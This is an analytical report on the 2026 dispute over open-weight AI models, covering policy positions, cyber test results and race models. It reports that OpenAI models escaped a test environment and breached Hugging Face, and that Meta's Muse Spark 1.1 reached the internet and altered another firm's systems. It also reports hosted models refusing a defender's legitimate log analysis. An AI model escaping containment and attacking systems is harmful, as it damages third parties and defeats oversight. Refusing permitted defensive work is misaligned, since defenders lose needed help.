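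The officials mainly accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his agency viewed this as a form of intellectual property theft. If the accusation is true, Chinese developers cheaply acquired abilities that American companies had spent heavily to develop, then used them to compete with those companies. RedMonk called the accusations unsubstantiated. It also noted that copyright law is unclear on distillation, so companies usually object that it breaks their terms of service.

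A developer can keep a distilled model closed, so proof of distillation would be a reason to act against the developer responsible, but not against open weights in general. Supporters of open models worried that officials would fail to make this distinction and restrict models that developers had built independently.

Start-ups replied first, when the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on July 22 on behalf of 179 founders and member companies (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). The association asked for safeguards that depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, rather than on whether its weights are public. It cited a survey of founders backed by the investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of the responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models, mainly through American hosts or on their own hardware. A ban on Chinese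 models would have hurt many of these companies, even though they mostly paid American suppliers.

On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and RedMonk counted 235 within about a week. The August version lists about 270, including Amazon, SpaceX and France's Mistral, but not Anthropic. The argument over banning K3 began before Moonshot published the model's weights on July 27.

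### What the signatories argue

The signatories repeat the Action Plan's points about private data and dependence on a single provider. They also argue that open weights save users from paying the highest prices for every task, and they expect more competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as models.

On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in models they can inspect. Closed models can also fail or be breached, and relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. The signatories therefore want the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for computing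 power, datasets and testing tools that start-ups and researchers can share. They defend distillation as a common technique, but accept that targeted legal and commercial measures are needed against unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

An incident that month supports their argument about defenders. OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help, according to Axios, so it used an open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM, on its own machines. Providers could make safeguards less of an obstacle by giving approved defenders a version that refuses less, but a defender without approval might have to ask for it in the middle of an attack.

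### Anthropic's case

On July 27 Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the US has and use them for military superiority or repression, which it could do whether or not the weights were public. He suggested that the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret for the Chinese army and security services.

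Amodei also worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to these dangers, because developers lose control of a released model. But he argues that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

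He proposed three other measures:

- keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and stop smuggling;
- act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he says can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones;
- require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed, and exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities.

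The tests would show whether a particular open release was too dangerous. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global to work, and thought China might agree to limited cooperation against AI-enabled biological weapons because it would benefit too.

Anthropic and the signatories therefore disagree less than the dispute suggested. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition in at least some uses. He rejects the claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. The signatories' examples of defence all come from cybersecurity, where a defender can often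 copy a fix to many machines within hours, so their argument is much weaker for biological weapons.

Some critics suspected that Anthropic wanted to protect its closed models from competition. Amodei noted that the proposed ban would have done that, but he opposed it. Anthropic would also gain commercially from tighter chip controls and less distillation, since both would slow its Chinese rivals.

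The Next Web said Anthropic's stance was inconsistent with its position in June, when the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic called that order disproportionate and said the capability that prompted it was widely available from other models. According to The Next Web, this was the signatories' own argument, since a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules. But Amodei made much the same argument against banning Chinese models. The argument is a stronger objection to his proposal for mandatory tests, which would do little about developers in countries that didn't require them.

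The law firm Mishcon de Reya objected that keeping AI out of the wrong state's hands may be good US policy but "is not a safety argument". This reasonably describes Amodei's main worry, but his other concern, about attacks and misaligned models, applies to open weights from any country.

### Do business models predict positions?

The list of signatories partly supports Axios' view that business interests predict positions on open weights. The signatories include the chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, cloud companies such as Microsoft and CoreWeave, and firms such as Together AI and Fireworks AI that host other developers' models. All of them can expect more business when more good models are free.

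But selling closed models isn't enough to turn a company against open weights. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX all sell them and still signed the letter, while Anthropic refused. Google's signature is easy to explain, since the company also rents out computing power. OpenAI's is harder to explain, because two days before the letter came out, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models.

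OpenAI's position may not have changed much in those few days. Its spokesperson had already told Axios that Chinese advances were "not an argument against openness", while asking for a national framework to evaluate new models. The letter opposes a ban but does not commit signatories to release anything, and it leaves room for action against unlawful distillation, which OpenAI wanted. OpenAI could therefore sign it without giving up much. Refusing could have hurt it more, since Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described Anthropic, the only frontier laboratory to decline, as increasingly isolated from developers, policymakers and partners.

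A company's business model predicts fairly well whether it will campaign for open weights, but is a poorer guide to which safety rules it will accept. Its position on detailed rules is better evidence of that than its signature on a general letter. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported a version of a safety bill that required independent tests every six months, public reports and penalties for noncompliance. OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements. Both companies sell mainly closed models, so their business models cannot explain the difference.

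### The US review framework

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on catastrophic AI risks. It set up a process for the government to review frontier models before release, and the White House finished a framework for these reviews in August. Developers can choose to submit closed models, and officials examine them under agreed security terms.

The framework appears to exempt open models, but reports differ on how broadly. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to any open-weight models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports a narrower provision, that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models once they have been released. The difference matters for models whose weights are due to be published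 but have not been yet. Outsiders cannot check which account is right, because the framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that open-source developers had largely missed the preview that bigger companies received.

Earlier export rules also focused on closed models. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Trump administration withdrew them in May 2025, before the main requirements took effect.

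In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) considers the exemption a mistake. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta then planned to release the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing a model's weights is no reason to skip tests that a closed model would have to pass. He adds that the US would have more influence in safety talks with China if it required every model to pass its tests before entering the American market.

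The exemption also favours Chinese developers to some extent, since they make most of the best open models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI and helped write the Action Plan, has warned that large companies could use safety rules to keep smaller competitors out. Others in the administration wanted to act against Chinese models in other ways. Officials had considered putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist, making American hosts liable for security breaches, and advising against using the models. In August Axios described the question as far from resolved.

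In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate voluntary accord with the White House. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, they have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January 2027. Meta and Nvidia publish weights, so the accord covers some open-weight developers. Amazon, which released Ergo in December, is not a signatory.

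### The bills in Congress

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three major bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
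| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Federal safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open weights in any of the bills. A power to block release would matter more for open models than closed ones, because a regulator could not recall published weights. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could also be harder on open-weight developers, who cannot stop a copy that misbehaves on someone else's computer, especially if they were also liable for versions that other people had modified.

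Small developers might avoid most of these duties. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, based its requirements on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. At the recent pace of releases, developers could publish several more generations of open-weight models in that time.

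### Why other states want weights they can keep

Other governments saw in June 2026 how quickly they could lose access to an American model. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, even one inside the US, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly separate users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, and businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. International access to Fable returned on July 1. By then, Woodward and Rogoyski report, the French president had warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

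France has a domestic AI company, Mistral, so supporting open models can help a French firm and make the country less dependent on American ones. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants the EU to direct its public procurement, worth about €2 trillion a year, towards European open-weight developers, which would give them customers without direct subsidies. The think tank also calls for safety standards and defences against misuse, because one serious incident could discredit openness altogether.

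Britain has less control over its best-known laboratory, Google DeepMind, which began in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. A group of British firms is building an open-weight national model on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that draws about 5 megawatts. A single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. The project can give Britain a model it controls, but probably not one that matches the best American models.

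Governments also want models that work well in their own languages, which foreign developers may neglect if few speakers are paying customers. India has supported Sarvam, a developer whose models are trained on Indian languages and already used in health and education. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can adapt an open-weight model to its language for less than $10 million. A single training run for a large frontier model, by contrast, is likely to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

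Even wealthy states depend on others. The United Arab Emirates produced the Falcon family of open-weight models and has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024. It still relies on American chips, and it accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

### How secure is the insurance?

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that open weights protect a state from losing access to closed models, but that foreign rules can weaken this protection. China could stop its companies from publishing their next models. The US could restrict which Chinese models American companies and allies may use, which would affect any government that uses those models through an American cloud provider. The table applies their argument to three ways of using AI.

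| Event | Closed model on foreign servers | Chinese open model on an American cloud | Stored weights on a state's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's government bars foreign users | Access ends | Existing versions keep working | Existing versions keep working |
| The US bars its companies from hosting the Chinese model | No direct effect | Access ends | Existing versions keep working |
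| The developer stops publishing weights | No direct effect | No newer versions | No newer versions |
| Foreign suppliers stop selling chips | No immediate effect | No immediate effect | Existing servers work, but the state cannot easily expand |

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights and keep enough servers in their own countries to run them, which they estimate would cost between tens of millions and a few hundred million dollars. They also advise governments to practise switching to the stored model, so that they keep some of their abilities if the model they normally use is suddenly withdrawn.

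This explains much of the disagreement between the United States and governments that have no leading laboratory. If the United States banned Chinese weights, American companies would still have the best closed models, which are American. A country that copied the ban would lose many of the best alternatives to those models and depend more on the US government, which has already cut off access once.

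Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The US kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe, though an ally, built its own system, Galileo. Few states can afford to build their own frontier AI, and downloading weights is a much cheaper precaution. But a stored model does not improve, while attackers can switch to newer ones, so a state that relies on it for cyber defence will gradually fall behind.

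## Whom does withholding weights delay?

A developer that withholds a model's weights on safety grounds hopes to delay people who would misuse them. Withholding them also delays the hospitals, banks and software maintainers that could use the model to protect themselves. Some in both groups will get a similar model another way, such as by training one, stealing one or waiting for a rival's release. How much withholding improves safety therefore depends on how long each group has to wait.

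### Marginal risk

A model that is good at hacking adds little danger if every hacker already has one just as good. Analysts therefore try to estimate a release's marginal risk, the risk it adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an international group of experts published in February 2026, measures this against other technologies as well as existing models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) finds that most evaluations still do not make this comparison systematically. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.ai, which has an interest in how regulators judge open releases.

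According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a 2024 US government report concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The report recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and respond as they improved.

People can remove the safeguards on a downloaded model. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the wish to do so, but Tse and colleagues warn that one skilled team can publish an altered copy for everyone else to use. Hosting sites can delete such copies, which stops many casual users but not someone who has kept the files. Attackers can also study a released model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

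Estimates of marginal risk depend heavily on the baseline. If each of eight releases raises the yearly risk of a serious attack by 10% compared with the release before, together they more than double the risk, even though no single increase looks alarming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about such accumulation. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available, partly because other developers have said the same and released theirs.

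### What tests of open models have found

The most detailed public tests of how open models could help an attacker concern cybersecurity. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from two tests. The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The second is the 32-step simulated intrusion that AISI had already used on GLM-5.2.

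| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code on the target (of 41) | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the intrusion (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Intrusions completed (in 10 attempts) | Not reported | 1 | 6 or 7 for the most capable |

The 76% comes from Shen, and the other figures come from the assessment. GLM-5.2 is a better baseline for K3's marginal risk than the American models, because anyone could already download it. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average, and it completed the whole intrusion once. K3 was clearly behind the American models, but that comparison is a poor guide to marginal risk because the testers had switched off those models' external safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on.

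K3 was also already available on Moonshot's servers, where its safeguards did not stop the testers' attacks. Publishing the weights therefore did not create the ability to misuse K3, but it did give people a copy that Moonshot could neither monitor nor withdraw.

The simulated intrusion is easier than a real one because the model starts with access to an undefended network, setting off an alarm carries no penalty, and the designers made sure the intrusion could be completed. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself if someone tells it to and gives it access to their networks.

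Cheap models also let an attacker try more often. In July, AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the intrusion cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro did not get as far. These estimates exclude the attacker's own work and the cost of getting into a target.

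Moonshot said it had reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). AISI nevertheless calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks, which had stronger security than the earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. GLM-5.2, K3 and K3.1 Pro came out within about five months. A reviewer who compared each one only with its predecessor would have underestimated what the three added in total.

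AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests, so none of this is evidence about biological weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda by scientists from several countries, says that testers should assess an open model after fine-tuning it for harmful purposes, because an attacker could do the same. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss in 2025 and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. Developers have since released stronger open models, which that result does not cover.

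### How long each group would wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to compare how long different attackers and defenders wait for a capable AI model when its weights are withheld. It considers a laboratory that has an AI model useful for both attack and defence and is deciding whether to release the weights. Skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model, buying access through intermediaries or using a foreign release. Ordinary defenders, such as small organisations and the people who maintain shared software, often lack those routes. Casual attackers mostly use whatever is freely available.

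Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate, *λ*, per year. The average wait is then 1/*λ* years, and the chance of still having no substitute after *t* years is

exp(−*λt*)

In the baseline case, *λ* is 0.95 for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so skilled attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders wait 1.43 years. The chance of still lacking a substitute after one year is exp(−0.95), or about 39%, for a skilled attacker and exp(−0.70), or about 50%, for a defender.

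If the laboratory had released the weights at the start, everyone in both groups would have had the model by then. Release makes no difference to people who would have found a substitute. Release therefore gives the ability to the 39 of every 100 skilled attackers and the 50 of every 100 defenders who would otherwise have lacked it. The table applies the same formula to other periods and assumes that casual attackers have no other way to get the ability.

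| Time since the laboratory withheld the weights | Skilled attackers without a substitute | Defenders without a substitute | Casual attackers without a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | 100% |
| 3 years | 6% | 12% | 100% |

Under these assumptions, withholding weights delays defenders more than it delays skilled attackers. After two years, 85% of skilled attackers have a substitute, compared with 75% of defenders. But withholding works very well against casual attackers, who would gain nearly the full benefit of a release.

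The comparison so far assumes that the AI model is equally useful to attackers and defenders. Commey's baseline instead sets its usefulness at 1.10 for skilled attackers and 0.95 for defenders. With these values, release adds 0.43 units of capability per skilled attacker and 0.47 per defender after one year, so the defenders' advantage is 0.05, compared with 0.11 under equal usefulness. The advantage disappears once the model is about 28% more useful for attack than for defence.

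The advantage also depends on skilled attackers finding substitutes faster than defenders do. In one of Commey's counterexamples, defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and skilled attackers at only 0.2. Release then adds 3.7 times as much capability to the attackers as to the defenders. Laboratories could create a similar situation by giving trusted defenders early access to closed models, if they reached enough defenders.

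### Why the waits do not settle the question

Releasing weights can add more to defenders' capabilities than to skilled attackers' and still increase total harm. An attacker who finds a flaw with the model's help may be able to exploit it at once, while a defender who writes a fix still has to test it and get people to install it. The harm done by casual attackers could also outweigh defenders' gains. But open weights have benefits besides security, such as privacy and competition.

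Commey combines these effects into a single welfare score for each of four policies, where a higher score is better. He repeats the calculation for 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Score in the baseline case | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Access for selected defenders, then public weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
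| Hosted or gated access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline case, immediate release ranks a close second even though skilled attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do. Default safeguards improve the score because they deter some casual attackers, though skilled ones can remove them.

The percentages depend on which assumptions Commey tried, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Hosted access is best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse (the lowest quarter of the range), but in 38.2% of those with the most. Its overall share falls to 7.7% when Commey narrows all the assumptions' ranges and rises to 32.3% when he widens them.

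The ranking also depends heavily on the penalty for irreversibility. The baseline subtracts 0.38 from the score of immediate release with safeguards, because nobody can recall the weights. If the penalty were above about 0.73, hosted access would score better. A model that could help someone start a pandemic might justify a much larger penalty.

Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured:

- how long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute;
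- how long defenders take, and what it costs them, to get one that they can legally use;
- how long defenders need to turn access into working protection;
- how many people attack only because a model is freely available, and how much harm they do;
- how much extra protection comes from having more defenders involved, and whether capability is cheaper to turn into attack or defence;
- how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work, and how quickly a defender can get an exception.

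The rates of 0.95 and 0.70 are therefore illustrations, and even the assumption that skilled attackers are faster is unproven. One plausible reason they might be faster is that they could steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. But as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights.

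AISI's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones don't show when a small company can use an open model, because that date differs from the date its weights appear. The estimates do point to a weakness in Commey's calculation, which assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently. A new open-weight model becomes available to both groups at once. If most people are waiting for the next such model, skilled attackers have much less of a head start, and casual attackers may not wait much longer than anyone else.

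A single laboratory that withholds its weights would then delay everyone by some months. AISI describes the gap as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. This helps only if they use that time to fix weaknesses. The delay would be longer if other developers also withheld comparable models.

A company that withholds weights does not delay attackers who already have an equivalent model, such as a foreign state with its own frontier laboratory. Commey finds that withholding is then worthwhile only if the reduction in casual misuse and in the risk of irreversible harm outweighs what defenders lose.

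### Does restriction move the risk elsewhere?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative may push people towards sources that are harder to supervise. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, is particularly concerned about countries that cannot train frontier models themselves. If they lose access to open weights, he expects some users to turn to unauthorised tools and others to depend more on foreign clouds or on providers outside Western regulation. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the graphics chips that AI models run on.

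His evidence shows that people get round restrictions, but little of it concerns restrictions on weights. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in breach of US export controls between October 2024 and May 2025. Determined buyers can evade such controls, but smuggling is slow, expensive and risky, so the controls may still have delayed many other buyers. Weights are easier to smuggle than chips because copying them costs almost nothing.

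He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using prohibited public AI tools. This is a clear example of people ignoring a ban, but such tools typically run on a provider's servers, where the provider can still monitor them. Use of a model on a private machine is already hidden, so restricting open weights could make some AI use more visible. Gomes' argument fits better where people now use open models through supervised cloud companies and would otherwise turn to less careful companies.

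Gomes accepts that the effect of restricting weights depends on what other access users have. A government that restricts weights but subsidises monitored access would keep more users where someone can audit them, although people trying to evade supervision would still leave. He prefers to keep weights open and build checks into the chips that run them. Older chips would lack those checks, and he acknowledges that the transition would be difficult.

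Restricting a model can move risk elsewhere only if users can get the same ability from another source. A ban on Kimi K3 in one country would probably have sent many users to another copy or a similar model. If only one laboratory could make a model with a new and dangerous ability, withholding the weights would leave most people with no substitute until someone else caught up. The argument that restrictions move risk elsewhere is therefore strongest for abilities that are already widespread, where marginal risk is also low.

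Another reason for caution with new abilities is that a government can lift a restriction if it finds that the restriction drives people to worse sources, but it cannot undo a release. Waiting can also cause permanent harm, such as when criminals shut down a hospital that a better-equipped security team would have protected. The case for waiting is probably stronger for biological weapons than for cyberattacks, because nobody can reverse a pandemic, while organisations can repair their systems after most cyberattacks.

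### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face's use of GLM to analyse the July 2026 breach is an example of a defender relying on open weights. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset, which exploited flaws in the software that processes uploaded data. Over a weekend the attacking AI agent stole credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers. It left a log of more than 17,000 events.

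The log was full of real attack commands. The security team first tried hosted models, which blocked its requests because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, identifies these models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then used GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days. With this model, the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

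The breach shows that safeguards can delay a legitimate defender at a critical moment, and that a defender does not always need the best model, since GLM-5.2 was months behind the leading closed ones. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that defenders need wide access to near-frontier tools "within hours or even minutes". Hugging Face promotes and hosts open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The company was more restrained in its own disclosure, writing that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

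The breach is much weaker evidence about what happens when attackers get open weights, because the attack did not require them. OpenAI's own models carried it out, including one the company had not released, and OpenAI said that, for the test, it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks. The attack did not result from ordinary hosted access, nor would making weights public have prevented it.

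One case also cannot show how often hosted models refuse defenders' requests. Nobody ran GLM-5.2 and an unrestricted closed model on the same log, so it is unclear how much of the speed was due to GLM-5.2 in particular. For these reasons, Commey treats the breach as an illustration and does not use it to set any of his numbers.

Defenders could also get help without public weights. After the breach, OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive safety filters, as Martin reported in The Record. A provider could also license a private copy that defenders run on their own machines. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 quickly because it had the hardware and the engineers. A small hospital without a suitable server would have to rent one during an attack, and might get help sooner from a hosted model if the provider had already approved the hospital for access.

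## Does open release make the AI race more dangerous?

Releasing weights may also affect how carefully other developers work. A laboratory far ahead of its rivals has time to stop and fix a safety problem, while one with a rival close behind may be afraid to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), argued that openness could shorten the leader's head start when it needs one. By openness he mainly meant publishing code, algorithms and scientific findings as soon as they exist, which reveals more than releasing weights does.

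Bostrom reasoned that if every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. The leader then can't pause, or accept a safety measure that makes its AI much slower or less capable, without losing its place. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

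Bostrom also saw benefits in openness. Outsiders can spot dangers that a developer has overlooked, since developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, which are simpler to test. Openness also makes it harder for one group to monopolise advanced AI. And developers who expect to share in the benefits whoever wins the race have less reason to put speed before safety. He called his conclusions tentative, but thought a closer race would make advanced AI harder to control.

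### Nine months or three

If the leader's closest follower is nine months behind, the leader can pause for up to nine months without being overtaken. If an open release cuts the gap to three months, the leader can pause for only three. In one of Bostrom's examples, a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system is finished. The leader could do that work without being overtaken if it had a nine-month lead, but not a three-month one.

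This assumes that the leader would spend the time on safety, and that it is at least as careful as its followers. If it is reckless, a smaller gap might help a more careful developer overtake it. The example also assumes that followers keep the same pace while the leader pauses. Followers that distil the leader's models would probably slow down if it stopped launching new ones. Distillation can also work on models that the leader only sells access to, so part of the narrowing would happen even if nobody published weights.

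Finally, the release has to narrow the gap between the leader and its *closest* rival. The best open-weight model trails the best public closed one by about three months. But in October the analyst Patience (2026) placed Meta at the frontier alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *Edition 15*, so each of these companies probably has closed rivals less than three months behind. For now, those rivals limit how long a leader can pause. If the closed developers agreed to slow down together, open-weight developers would set that limit instead.

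### Different things to be open about

Bostrom did not treat all openness alike. The last column of the table applies his categories to the release of weights.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's assessment | Do published weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, if it reveals little else | Partly, since outsiders can study the model |
| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust | No |
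| Current abilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare, but the race may intensify | Abilities only |
| Algorithms and code | Risky near the final stage of the race | Partly, since the model's structure is visible but its training is not |

A developer can therefore be open in the ways that Bostrom favours while keeping its weights private, or publish weights and say little about its plans. He also thought that openness about algorithms has smaller downsides early on, because the findings will have spread anyway by the time AI becomes dangerous. A developer could start open and become more secretive later, but then nobody could rely on it to share its most advanced AI.

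### How a lead buys safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the link between a team's lead and its safety. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much teams mind losing. At 0 they don't care who wins, and at 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

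When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level is

*s* = *Δ* / *e*

up to a maximum of 1, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. The second team has two choices. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To win, it has to set its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. Taking that risk is worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *Δ*/*e*, so the leader can be that careful and no more.

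With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.9 allows a safety level of 90%, and a lead of 0.3 allows only 30%. But if enmity also fell to one third, the leader could return to a safety level of 90%. Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity, so openness can affect both the lead and enmity. The next table applies their formulas to teams whose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

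| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability, even its own | Chance of disaster if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

In this model of the race, the danger increases when there are more teams and when teams know more about their rivals. Rivals can learn how capable an AI system is from its published weights, but they can learn nearly as much by paying for hosted access. The race model's percentages mean little, because it assumes that there is a single winner and that a team can speed up only by taking more risk.

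### Who chooses to open

Armstrong and colleagues take the size of the lead as given. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when a team in a race would open its model. They assume that a team wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible, or as little behind. Opening the model brings the team improvements and recruits from outside, but it also lets rivals learn from the team's work. The team opens its model if it gains more from doing so than its best rival does.

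Suppose the leader has made 10 units of progress and the follower 7. If the follower opens its model, it gains 2 and the leader gains only 0.5, because it has less to learn from a weaker model, so the lead falls from 3 to 1.5. If the leader opened its model instead, it might gain 2 while the follower gained 4, which would cut the lead from 3 to 1. The follower therefore opens its model and the leader keeps its own closed, much as Chinese and American developers, respectively, have mostly done.

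Together, the two models imply that open release by a team in second place makes the race more dangerous. Such a team opens only when doing so brings it closer to the leader, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a smaller lead makes the leader less careful. A leader that opens by choice does so only when this extends its lead, which leaves it more time for safety. A law that forced the leader to open could shrink its lead and leave it less time for safety.

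Mladenovic and colleagues measure social benefit by total scientific progress and have no variable for safety, so their model alone can't show whether openness is dangerous. They also leave out commercial reasons for releasing weights, such as a shortage of chips. A firm with such reasons might publish even when its rivals learn more than it does.

One experiment suggests that people take more risks when they are behind in a race and fewer when they are ahead, and that they tend to copy an opponent's unsafe moves. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose to move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but made a setback more likely if the player won or tied. The results suggest that a narrower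 gap could make the leader less careful and the follower more careful.

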